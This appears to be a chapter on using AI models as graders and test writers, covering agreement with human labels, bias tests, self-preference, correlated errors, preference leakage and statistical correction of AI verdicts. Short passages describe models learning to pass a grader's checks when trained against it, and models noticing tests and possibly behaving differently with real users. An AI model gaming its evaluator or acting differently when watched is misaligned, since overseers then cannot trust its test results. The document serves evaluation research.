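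When Ravi and colleagues added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training, the score on that part rose to 85.8%. This suggests natural errors are worth collecting for training as well as for testing. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) was more cautious in its own comparison, leaving out Lynx's results on four datasets that Lynx had been trained on.

Strong general models can also improve with a few examples. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, put nine worked examples in the prompt for OpenAI's o1. On a cleaned-up set of claims, o1 scored 88.7 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the two labels. MiniCheck, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights, scored 81.2. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that required several steps of reasoning or involved complex material such as financial tables. On one set of these, it scored 59.3, compared with 75.1 for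 o1.

The best agreement figures come from tests in which people had a reference answer. *CrossHallu* (2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's verdicts on 180 answers to English and Arabic questions. The people saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not GPT-4o's verdict. GPT-4o and the people agreed on 91.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.82. A second coefficient, which is less sensitive to how common failures are, was also 0.82, so the base rate probably does not explain the agreement.

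### A paired test for bias

Unlike hallucination, bias usually shows only when you compare replies to different people. If the pharmacy's AI assistant doesn't tell a woman with chest pain to see a doctor, that may be bad advice, but it's evidence of bias only if the assistant treats men differently.

The pharmacy can test this by sending the same question under a woman's name and a man's name. One pair is not enough, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the assistant recommends a doctor 65% of the time whatever the name. In about 23% of pairs (0.65 × 0.35), only the man would get the recommendation. Each of these pairs would look like bias against women, even though only the woman would get the recommendation in just as many pairs.

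Now suppose the assistant recommends a doctor to 70% of men and 60% of women. Only the man gets the recommendation in 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of pairs, and only the woman in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. The difference of 10 percentage points is the gap between the two groups. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points, too wide to tell this gap from zero. With 1,000 pairs, it would be about 4 points.

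The grader in this test only has to decide whether each reply recommends a doctor, not whether it is biased, and its decisions are fairly easy to check against human labels. The name should be hidden from the grader, which might itself be biased. If the grader's error rates are the same for both groups, the measured gap will be smaller than the real one. For example, a grader that recognises 90% of the recommendations and wrongly finds one in 10% of the other replies would turn a gap of 10 points into 8.

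*Fairness Testing in GenAI* describes a similar test by GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, of a product that helps teachers write testimonials about students. The testers varied the inputs in the product's own template and counted adjectives linked to stereotypical personality traits. They also used regression to separate the effect of a student's gender or race from that of other details, such as academic achievements. Counting words is crude, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular testimonial.

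### OpenAI's study of users' names

In October 2024, OpenAI used a grader for a more subjective judgement. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names. The researchers generated replies to about 1.1 million real requests for users with different names. GPT-4o then read pairs of replies to the same request and decided whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

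One request asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting teaching projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man could count as a stereotype. But this could also happen by chance, so Eloundou and colleagues subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes, such as teaching projects for the man and engineering for the woman:

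net rate = (rate of stereotypes) − (rate of reversed stereotypes).

The researchers first told the grader which group had received each reply. The grader labeled almost any difference between replies a harmful stereotype, often even when the researchers swapped the groups. They fixed much of this by hiding the groups and having the grader work out which reply would fit the stereotype. They also presented each pair of replies in both orders.

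The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random English requests for every model tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when it was asked to write stories.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers recruited a diverse group of online workers. For gender, the workers rated 50 pairs of replies to public requests. Similar studies for race compared replies to users with Asian-, Black- and Hispanic-sounding names with replies to users with white-sounding names. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed the workers' average ratings, and how often the two agreed in direction.

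| What GPT-4o and people rated | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian stereotypes | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black stereotypes | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic stereotypes | 0.34 | 41.8% |
| Which reply uses more technical terms | 0.67 | 76.0% |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 | 58.0% |

The grader was therefore a reasonable substitute for the average rater on gender, but not on Hispanic stereotypes. The figures for direction somewhat overstate the disagreement, because many ratings were close to zero, where the sign means little. The sample was also small, at about 50 pairs, so a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.56.

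On Hispanic stereotypes, the largest Llama 3.1 model's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's, twice that of GPT-4o. On gender, graders from other companies did not agree substantially better with people than GPT-4o did, and Eloundou and colleagues drew that conclusion about these graders overall. A developer has to check graders separately for each group, and may need a different one for each.

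Even the gender result is weak evidence of how many stereotypes the grader misses. The researchers chose the 50 pairs to cover the full range of GPT-4o's ratings, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would. In ordinary use, almost every pair gets a rating near zero. If people would object to one in 500 of those pairs, a check of 50 of them would probably include none that people would object to.

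The grader could also be certain when people were divided. In one case, two replies corrected the same ungrammatical sentence. GPT-4o was 100% confident that one used simpler language, while 55% of people chose the other. Eloundou and colleagues saw reasonable arguments for both.

### Political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and an emotionally charged version from each side. A grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five problems:

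- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when there are several legitimate ones
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The scores run from 0 (no bias) to 1. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias.

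OpenAI validated the grader with reference answers that it had written to illustrate its own standard of objectivity, and even those didn't get the ideal score of zero. OpenAI gives no figure for agreement with human raters, so a reader can't tell whether liberals and conservatives would accept the grader's scores.

The test also isn't strictly paired, because the liberal and conservative versions of a question differ in more than their politics. For example, one question about the border mentions children dying, while its counterpart describes an invasion. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones, but that might be because they are more provocative.

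Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the company used GPT-5 to repeat part of an evaluation it had first graded with Claude. On 250 prompts, the two graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The disagreement was partly about what "even-handed" means, which a more accurate grader wouldn't settle.

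### When people disagree with one another

People can agree very closely about hallucinations when they can check answers against a reference. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two people judged answers from 17 models using verified correct answers and supporting evidence. Their agreement (kappa) was at least 0.94 for every model. They also had a precise rule for distinguishing hallucinations, which were false claims presented as fact, from ordinary errors, which were wrong answers that expressed uncertainty.

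Without a precise rule, agreement can be much lower. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a model's instructions from its internal activity. When people marked which reconstructed instructions were invented, their kappa was only 0.53. The researchers then clarified the difference between an unsupported addition and an acceptable paraphrase, and kappa rose to 0.75 on a second set. Rewriting the AI grader's instructions along similar lines raised its kappa with the agreed human labels from 0.44 to 0.71. The researchers rewrote them after seeing the grader's results on those labels, so its agreement with people on new material may be somewhat lower.

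A clearer rule can also make bias ratings more consistent, but someone has to choose the rule. OpenAI's political test penalises one-sided answers only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and people disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate. Even near-perfect agreement between the grader and raters who follow OpenAI's definition might not persuade people who reject that definition.

Averages can hide these differences. Suppose one group of raters finds a harmful stereotype in 40 of 100 pairs, and another group finds one in only 10, all among those 40. A grader that copies the second group would agree with it perfectly. It would also agree with the first group on 70% of pairs, but it would catch only a quarter of those the first group considers harmful. A grader that followed the average of the two groups might match neither.

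Eloundou and colleagues balanced their raters by gender for the gender study and by race for each racial comparison. On gender, the average ratings from men and women were both close to the grader's. A developer can balance its raters across the groups its product affects and publish how closely the grader's ratings match each group's. If the groups disagree, the developer has to decide whose objections count as failures before it can train or choose a grader.

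### When the labels are wrong

Agreement studies treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes. If 7% of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader would agree with only 93% of them, and a grader that had learned to copy the labellers' mistakes could score higher.

The problem is worse for rare failures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and pharmacists catch all 10 but also mislabel 2% of the correct replies as wrong. They would label about 30 replies as wrong, of which about 20 are correct. Compared with their labels, a perfect grader would appear to miss two-thirds of the failures.

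Label errors are common in published tests too. Seo and colleagues had four strong models judge 1,749 claims from 14 collections. In 344 cases, a model contradicted the human label and gave reasoning that three graders approved. People then reviewed these cases and found that the label was wrong in 117, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

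Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims moved the fine-tuned MiniCheck from second to fifth among the models compared. The procedure may have favoured models similar to the four that picked the cases, though Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking.

Their sample included 100 claims from ExpertQA, the dataset on which checkers have barely improved since 2024. Half of these claims were originally labeled "unsupported". After the review, only 29 were, and 14 of the 100 were ambiguous. Bad labels could therefore partly explain the low scores.

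*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) rechecked labels on news summaries from two datasets. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash served as graders, and two people reviewed cases in which the graders and the original label did not all agree. When both graders contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the graders 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other.

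The reviewers were two of the study's authors, and they could see the graders' explanations. A confident explanation can persuade people, so these percentages are probably higher than they would have been in a blind review like the one for *CrossHallu*. Hiding the graders' verdicts and mixing the disputed cases with undisputed ones would be fairer.

Neither study would have found mistakes shared by the labellers and all the graders, because Seo and colleagues reviewed only claims on which a model had contradicted the label, and Atasoy and colleagues reviewed only summaries with some disagreement.

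## When the tester shares the faults of the model it tests

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant overstates a medicine's maximum dose because many web pages in its training data do. A grader trained on the same pages may pass the answer. The grader could miss this error even if it did well in an agreement study, because those studies measure how often a grader is wrong, not whether it errs on the same replies as the tested model.

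### Self-preference

*Self-preference* is a grader's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from others. Researchers had noticed it by 2023 in benchmarks graded by GPT-4. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported the first controlled study of its cause. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared summaries in pairs without being told which model wrote each one. Nobody had rated the summaries independently, but when two models graded the same pairs, the rates at which they preferred their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one must have been overrating its own.

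Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour text they recognise as their own. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it. The researchers accept that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

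A strong model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. To distinguish this from bias, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. On pairs of mathematics answers where exactly one was right, the strongest of the eleven, Qwen2.5-72B, was correct 97% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

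Both figures can be true because the model is seldom wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs, and the grader's own answer is right in 960 of them. If the grader chooses its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40, that choice is right in 960 of 994 cases, or 97%. A safety test is concerned with the 40 pairs where the grader's own answer is wrong.

Even the 86% may not be favouritism. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader votes for the replacement just as often, it is making a mistake but not favouring itself. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods went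 beyond what such mistakes would explain.

Some models still favoured their own answers. On a general-knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote on average, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. But on news summaries like those in the 2024 study, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less than they gave other models' weaker summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were weaker, so this result depends on another grader's judgement.

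These findings are more reassuring for people who rank models than for people who count failures. A grader that passes a wrong dose has missed a failure, whether it favoured its own text or got the dose wrong itself. The remedy depends on the cause. Disguising the author might reduce favouritism, but it won't help a grader that can't answer the question, which needs the official leaflet in its prompt.

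### Favouring the family

A developer who uses a sister model as the grader to avoid self-preference may still get grades that favor the tested model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models, with a grader from each family grading answers from all four. No model graded its own answers. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from its own family's grader than from the other three. The gap ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

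Comparing graders on the same family's answers is important because it holds answer quality fixed. With quality fixed, Qwen's and Yi's graders each gave their own family 7.6 extra points. A simpler method, which compares one grader's support for its own family with its support for others, made Qwen's grader look very biased and Yi's look fair, mostly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

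Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. Text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it, token by token, as other text, and the effect shrank by 61% when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this difference. The models date from 2024 and were also inconsistent graders. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 55% of their verdicts.

### Correlated errors

Suppose two graders each get 10% of verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of replies. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong on a share of

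*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the error rate of each. With ρ = 0.6, this is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%.

In 1,000 replies, the two graders would make 64 shared mistakes instead of 10. With pass-or-fail verdicts, they would also agree on 93% of replies instead of 82%. A developer who takes agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the graders more, even though their shared mistakes make them less trustworthy as a pair.

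The same formula applies to a grader and the model it tests. If the model gets 10% of its answers wrong, a grader with 90% overall accuracy misses 10% of those failures when its errors are independent of the model's. With the same accuracy but a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, it misses 64%.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models in general. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between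 them.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This overrated models that were less accurate than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. Real graders read the whole answer and may notice an error in it, so this experiment probably overstates the problem.

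Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested something closer to real grading. They had nine models grade written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scored with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

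To find out whether this went beyond families, they measured the similarity of any two models as

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp),

where *c*_obs is how often the two would choose the same option, and *c*_exp is how often they would if they had the same accuracy but made their mistakes independently. All nine graders gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. After allowing for the accuracy of the marked models, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

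Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. Goel and colleagues warn that people may rely more on AI graders as models improve, just when the graders are more likely to miss the same things as the models they grade. Their results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes graders to give similar models higher marks.

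### Panels of graders

Developers sometimes use several graders and take a majority vote, hoping that the others will outvote one that is wrong. That works well only if they make different mistakes. When *n* graders have the same error rate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine graders were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. No number of extra graders with that correlation could raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *RoPoLL* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a pool of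 13 graders and gets a ceiling of 1.4 to 2, depending on the data.

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent graders would have achieved.

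Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Ten graders built on small open-weight models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders, though each was right only about 63% of the time.

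The small models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of the frontier models. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of graders from 1.9 to 3.8, but didn't always make the verdicts more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel scored 71.3% to their 68.0%, but with only 300 questions the difference could be due to chance.

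Hossain and colleagues also used rewards to train three small models to grade, each with two different prompts, making six graders. After training, the graders' average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But their accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%, so the experiment can't show what happens when fine-tuning makes graders much better. Training several copies of one model is a poor way to build a panel, because two copies that differed only in their random training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

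A panel can also make a result look more certain than it is. If ten graders vote on 100 pairs of answers, a developer might treat the result as 1,000 separate observations. On one set of questions, that approach produced a significant difference in 28% of samples where counting each pair once did not. The *n* in the 3/*n* rule should therefore count replies, not graders' votes, so 300 replies that pass a panel of ten count as 300 tests.

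### Preference leakage

Many developers train models on text written by a teacher model. If the teacher or a related model then grades the trained model, the grader may favour answers that resemble its own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this effect its name.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, the teachers, each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers. The teachers then compared the students' answers to new questions. For a pair of teachers, the leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both. For example, if each student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher grades and 38% when the other one does, its average is 50% and the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%.

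The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral-7B as the student, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The score measures only differences between graders, so a result near zero could mean either that neither grader favours its student or that the two have similar preferences.

The table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students changed when the grader was less closely related to the teacher.

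| Relation between teacher and grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the grader's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row matters because the grader's habits passed through one student to the next. A developer that trains on text from an open-weight model may not know which models the open-weight model learned from.

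Hiding names doesn't help, because the graders were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers. The answers still carried traces of their teachers, since a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers in a neutral style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as those in mathematics, and larger on writing and other subjective tasks.

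Fine-tuned graders often learn from a teacher model's verdicts, as Prometheus did from GPT-4's. If the pharmacy's assistant learned to write from GPT-4o and its grader learned to grade from GPT-4o, the grader might approve of the assistant's style for the same reasons GPT-4o would, even if the two started from unrelated models. Li and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, so the size of the effect is unknown. Before training a grader, a developer can at least check which models supplied the training data for the assistant and the grader.

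### Training against the tester

Developers may try to fix the failures a tester finds by training the tested model on them, but the tester then stops being an independent check.

Suppose the assistant gives 500 wrong answers in 10,000, and the grader catches 400 of them. The developer then trains the assistant, using the grader's verdicts as rewards, until the grader finds nothing wrong. If the training removes only the failures that the grader can detect, 100 remain, a failure rate of 1%. The share of failures that the grader catches has fallen from 80% to zero. A developer who still assumes it is 80% would conclude, after the grader passes 10,000 replies, that the failure rate is below 0.04%.

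Training could also add failures that the grader misses. If the grader passes a confident wrong dose but fails a correct answer that is too cautious, the assistant gets a higher reward for being confidently wrong. A grader that learns from its own verdicts has a related problem. Kush Varshney of IBM, interviewed by Brodsky in *Who watches the AI watchers?*, compares such feedback to putting a microphone close to a speaker, which amplifies any noise.

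The nearest evidence is another experiment by Li and colleagues, in which students learned from a grader's choices between pairs of answers instead of from answers it had written. The leakage score was 5.2%, much lower than 23.6% but still positive. However, this score measures how much the grader favours a model it helped to train, not how many failures the grader no longer detects.

Test writers lose their independence in the same way, as GPT-Red did after OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Recent models also often write that they may be in a test. They may behave differently with real users, which makes any test result weaker evidence.

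### Keeping the tester independent

Choosing a grader from another family is easy, and both the family experiment and the leakage scores suggest that it reduces favouritism, but it does much less to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. When the panel of nine was cut to the best model from each family, it was worth 1.9 independent graders, slightly less than before. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 among frontier models from different companies, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models.

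Asking the grader to reason at length does not reliably help either. Chen and colleagues found that it made models less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. But Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results with their stricter baseline, and some Qwen models became more biased. In Kohli's experiment, written reasoning raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

A developer can guard against loss of independence by keeping one tester out of training. That tester supplies no rewards, examples or questions, and the developer uses it only to check the finished model. If the tester used in training finds almost no problems and the held-out one finds many, the model has learned to pass the first tester's checks. OpenAI's held-back attacks served this purpose for GPT-5.6.

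How well a held-out grader works depends on how different it is from the training grader. Suppose each misses 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, the held-out grader will catch 80% of the failures that the training grader misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both graders miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6% of failures. That is 68% of the failures that the training grader misses, so the held-out grader would catch only the other 32%. Graders trained by the same teacher may share many of their misses, in which case the second provides little independent check on the first.

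The most direct check is to mix replies with known failures into the grader's work and count how many it misses. If it catches all 60 such replies, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on its miss rate. The seeded replies should come from the tested model where possible, because the grader may find mistakes invented by a pharmacist or made by an unrelated model easier to catch than those it shares with the assistant. The developer has to renew the set after training against the grader, because the old catch rate no longer applies.

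Some evidence suggests that known answers help correct a grader's bias. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model. Adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, but rewording the answers or warning the grader about bias in the prompt didn't reduce it. Kim and colleagues also recommend checking each combination of grader and tested model against correct answers, since a grader that is accurate on one model's replies may share another model's mistakes.

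A developer could check a test writer by fine-tuning a known fault into a copy of the assistant and seeing whether the test writer finds it. If the copy overstates the dose of one medicine and the test writer misses this after asking thousands of questions, then finding no faults in the real assistant is only weak evidence that there are none.

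## Combining AI verdicts with human ones

Developers can also use human labels to correct the failure rate that a grader reports. The grader judges a large set of replies, people judge a small sample of the same replies, and the developer compares the two sets of verdicts on that sample to adjust the overall rate. This works even if the grader is biased, but it saves less human work than one might expect from the grader's accuracy. Combining people and AI to get better verdicts on individual replies has proved harder.

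### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose 10% of the pharmacy assistant's replies are wrong. A grader catches 80% of the wrong ones and also flags 5% of the good ones, so it flags

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 12.5%

of all replies. A developer who knows the grader's two rates can work backwards:

corrected failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate)/(catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Here that is (0.125 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 10%.

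*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the catch rate and the false-alarm rate from answers that both people and the grader have judged. It also notes that evaluations typically report the uncorrected figure, without a confidence interval. The interval matters because both rates are uncertain. If pharmacists label 500 random replies, about 450 will be good, so the false-alarm rate will have a margin of error of about 2 points. A false-alarm rate of 3% would give a corrected failure rate of 12.3%, while 7% would give 7.5%. A 2-point error in the catch rate would change the corrected failure rate by only about 0.3 points.

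Rates measured on one model can mislead when developers reuse them for the next. Suppose a new version of the assistant also gets 10% of replies wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the grader catches only 60% of them. The grader then flags 10.5% of replies, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives 7.3%, so the new version looks safer only because its mistakes are harder to spot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing rates between models by default, and treats a clear difference in the grader's accuracy between models as a strong warning. It adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead. The grader's accuracy can also vary between kinds of answer from the same model, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for in an extension of its estimate.

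### The prediction-powered estimate

Another method skips the error rates and measures the grader's bias directly:

estimate = (mean AI verdict on the large set) + (mean of human label minus AI verdict on the small set),

where a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0. Suppose pharmacists label 1,000 random replies and find 100 failures, while the grader flags 125 of the same replies. The mean difference is −2.5 points. If the grader flags 12.5% of another 100,000 replies, the estimate is 12.5 − 2.5 = 10%.

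Statisticians call this a prediction-powered estimate. It is unbiased even if the AI grader is bad, as long as the labelled replies are a random sample from the same source as the rest and the human labels are right. A good grader makes the estimate more precise. When the AI and human verdicts usually match, the difference between them varies little, so a small sample is enough to estimate its average. In this example, with a very large AI-graded set, the developer needs about 72% as many human labels as it would using people alone.

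With a weak grader, the same formula can be worse than ignoring the AI. If the grader caught only 60% of failures and flagged 10% of good replies, the developer would need about 42% more labels than with people alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a known remedy, which is to multiply every AI verdict by a weight λ:

estimate = λ × (mean AI verdict on the large set) + (mean of human label minus λ × AI verdict on the small set).

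Setting λ to 0 leaves out the grader's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the plain estimate. With a very large AI-graded set, the best λ is the covariance between the human labels and the AI verdicts, divided by the variance of the AI verdicts. For the original grader, the best λ is about 0.62, and the developer then needs only about 54% as many human labels as with people alone. Even the weak grader reduces the number slightly, to 82%.

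### Why the saving is limited

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the weighted estimate if it uses only these pass-or-fail verdicts. The developer still needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as it would without the AI grader, no matter how many replies the grader judges. Here ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the AI verdicts.

Their main theorem is that if a grader agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model answers correctly, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Such a grader can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

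The three imaginary graders from the earlier comparison of agreement measures show why. Each agreed with pharmacists on 95% of replies from an assistant that was right 95% of the time, so the theorem applies to all three. For each grader, the table gives the number of human labels needed as a share of the number needed with human grading alone.

| Grader | Labels needed, plain estimate | Labels needed, best weight |
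|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 100% |
| Catches half the failures | 105% | 78% |
| Catches all the failures | 100% | 53% |

Even the last grader raises as many false alarms as there are failures, so only half of its flags are correct. Its passes are always correct, but most replies are acceptable anyway.

In the first example, the grader is right on 93.5% of replies and the assistant on only 90%, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the saving is still under half. Dorner and colleagues also show that a grader that errs half as often as the tested model fails could at best reduce the number of labels to a quarter.

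The limit is hardest to avoid when the tested model is very good. If an assistant fails 1% of the time, a grader has to be right on more than 99% of replies before the theorem stops applying. The strongest new models are probably better than any available grader at some of their tasks. For those tasks, a developer should plan to collect at least half as many human labels as it would need without AI.

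Developers still need human labels even when an AI grader usually agrees with people. A grader that agrees with people on 95% of replies can still overestimate one model's failure rate by 5 points and underestimate another's by 5 points. Without correction, it can rank two models in the wrong order even when their failure rates are almost 10 points apart.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts choose between chatbots' answers. The best possible saving was less than half, and often much less, except when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the grader's probabilities increased the saving somewhat, but not beyond the limit when the tested model was better than the grader.

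The theorem assumes that people label replies chosen at random. Choosing a set number from each category can help, though in the researchers' tests it rarely made much difference for strong models. Making grading easier than answering is more promising. For example, a grader given the official leaflet may be far more accurate about doses than the assistant is. Dorner and colleagues also mention tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised grader, which is one of the better theoretical arguments for fine-tuning.

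The same mathematics applies to cheap human raters. If online workers are less accurate than the tested model, their labels can replace at most half of the pharmacists' labels.

AI verdicts can reduce human review much more when a developer wants to find and fix failures than when it wants to measure a failure rate. In the first example, a pharmacist who reads only the 125 flagged replies out of 1,000 finds 80 of the 100 failures.

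### People steering an AI test writer

People and AI can also write tests together. Microsoft released a tool for this, AdaTest, in 2022. Its users tested language programs such as sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative.

In AdaTest, the user starts a topic, such as statements about identity, with a few example tests. GPT-3 writes hundreds of similar ones, AdaTest runs them on the tested model, and the user looks only at the few that failed or came closest to failing. Some are not real failures, and the user discards them. For example, a classifier was right to call "I am tired of being silenced" negative. The tests the user keeps go into the next prompt, which steers GPT-3 towards relevant and difficult inputs. Even if the first tests all pass, the user can find real failures after a few rounds.

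Microsoft compared AdaTest with CheckList, a tool in which people write more of the tests themselves. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. People with no programming background found up to ten times as many with AdaTest as with another human-driven tool. These rates don't measure how many of the failures were distinct. The study also didn't include an AI test writer working alone, so its results can't establish how much the human steering added.

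Raters judged tests about their own political views to be twice as good when the people who wrote them shared those views as when the writers held opposing ones. A developer testing for bias therefore has good reason to recruit testers, as well as raters, from the groups its product affects.

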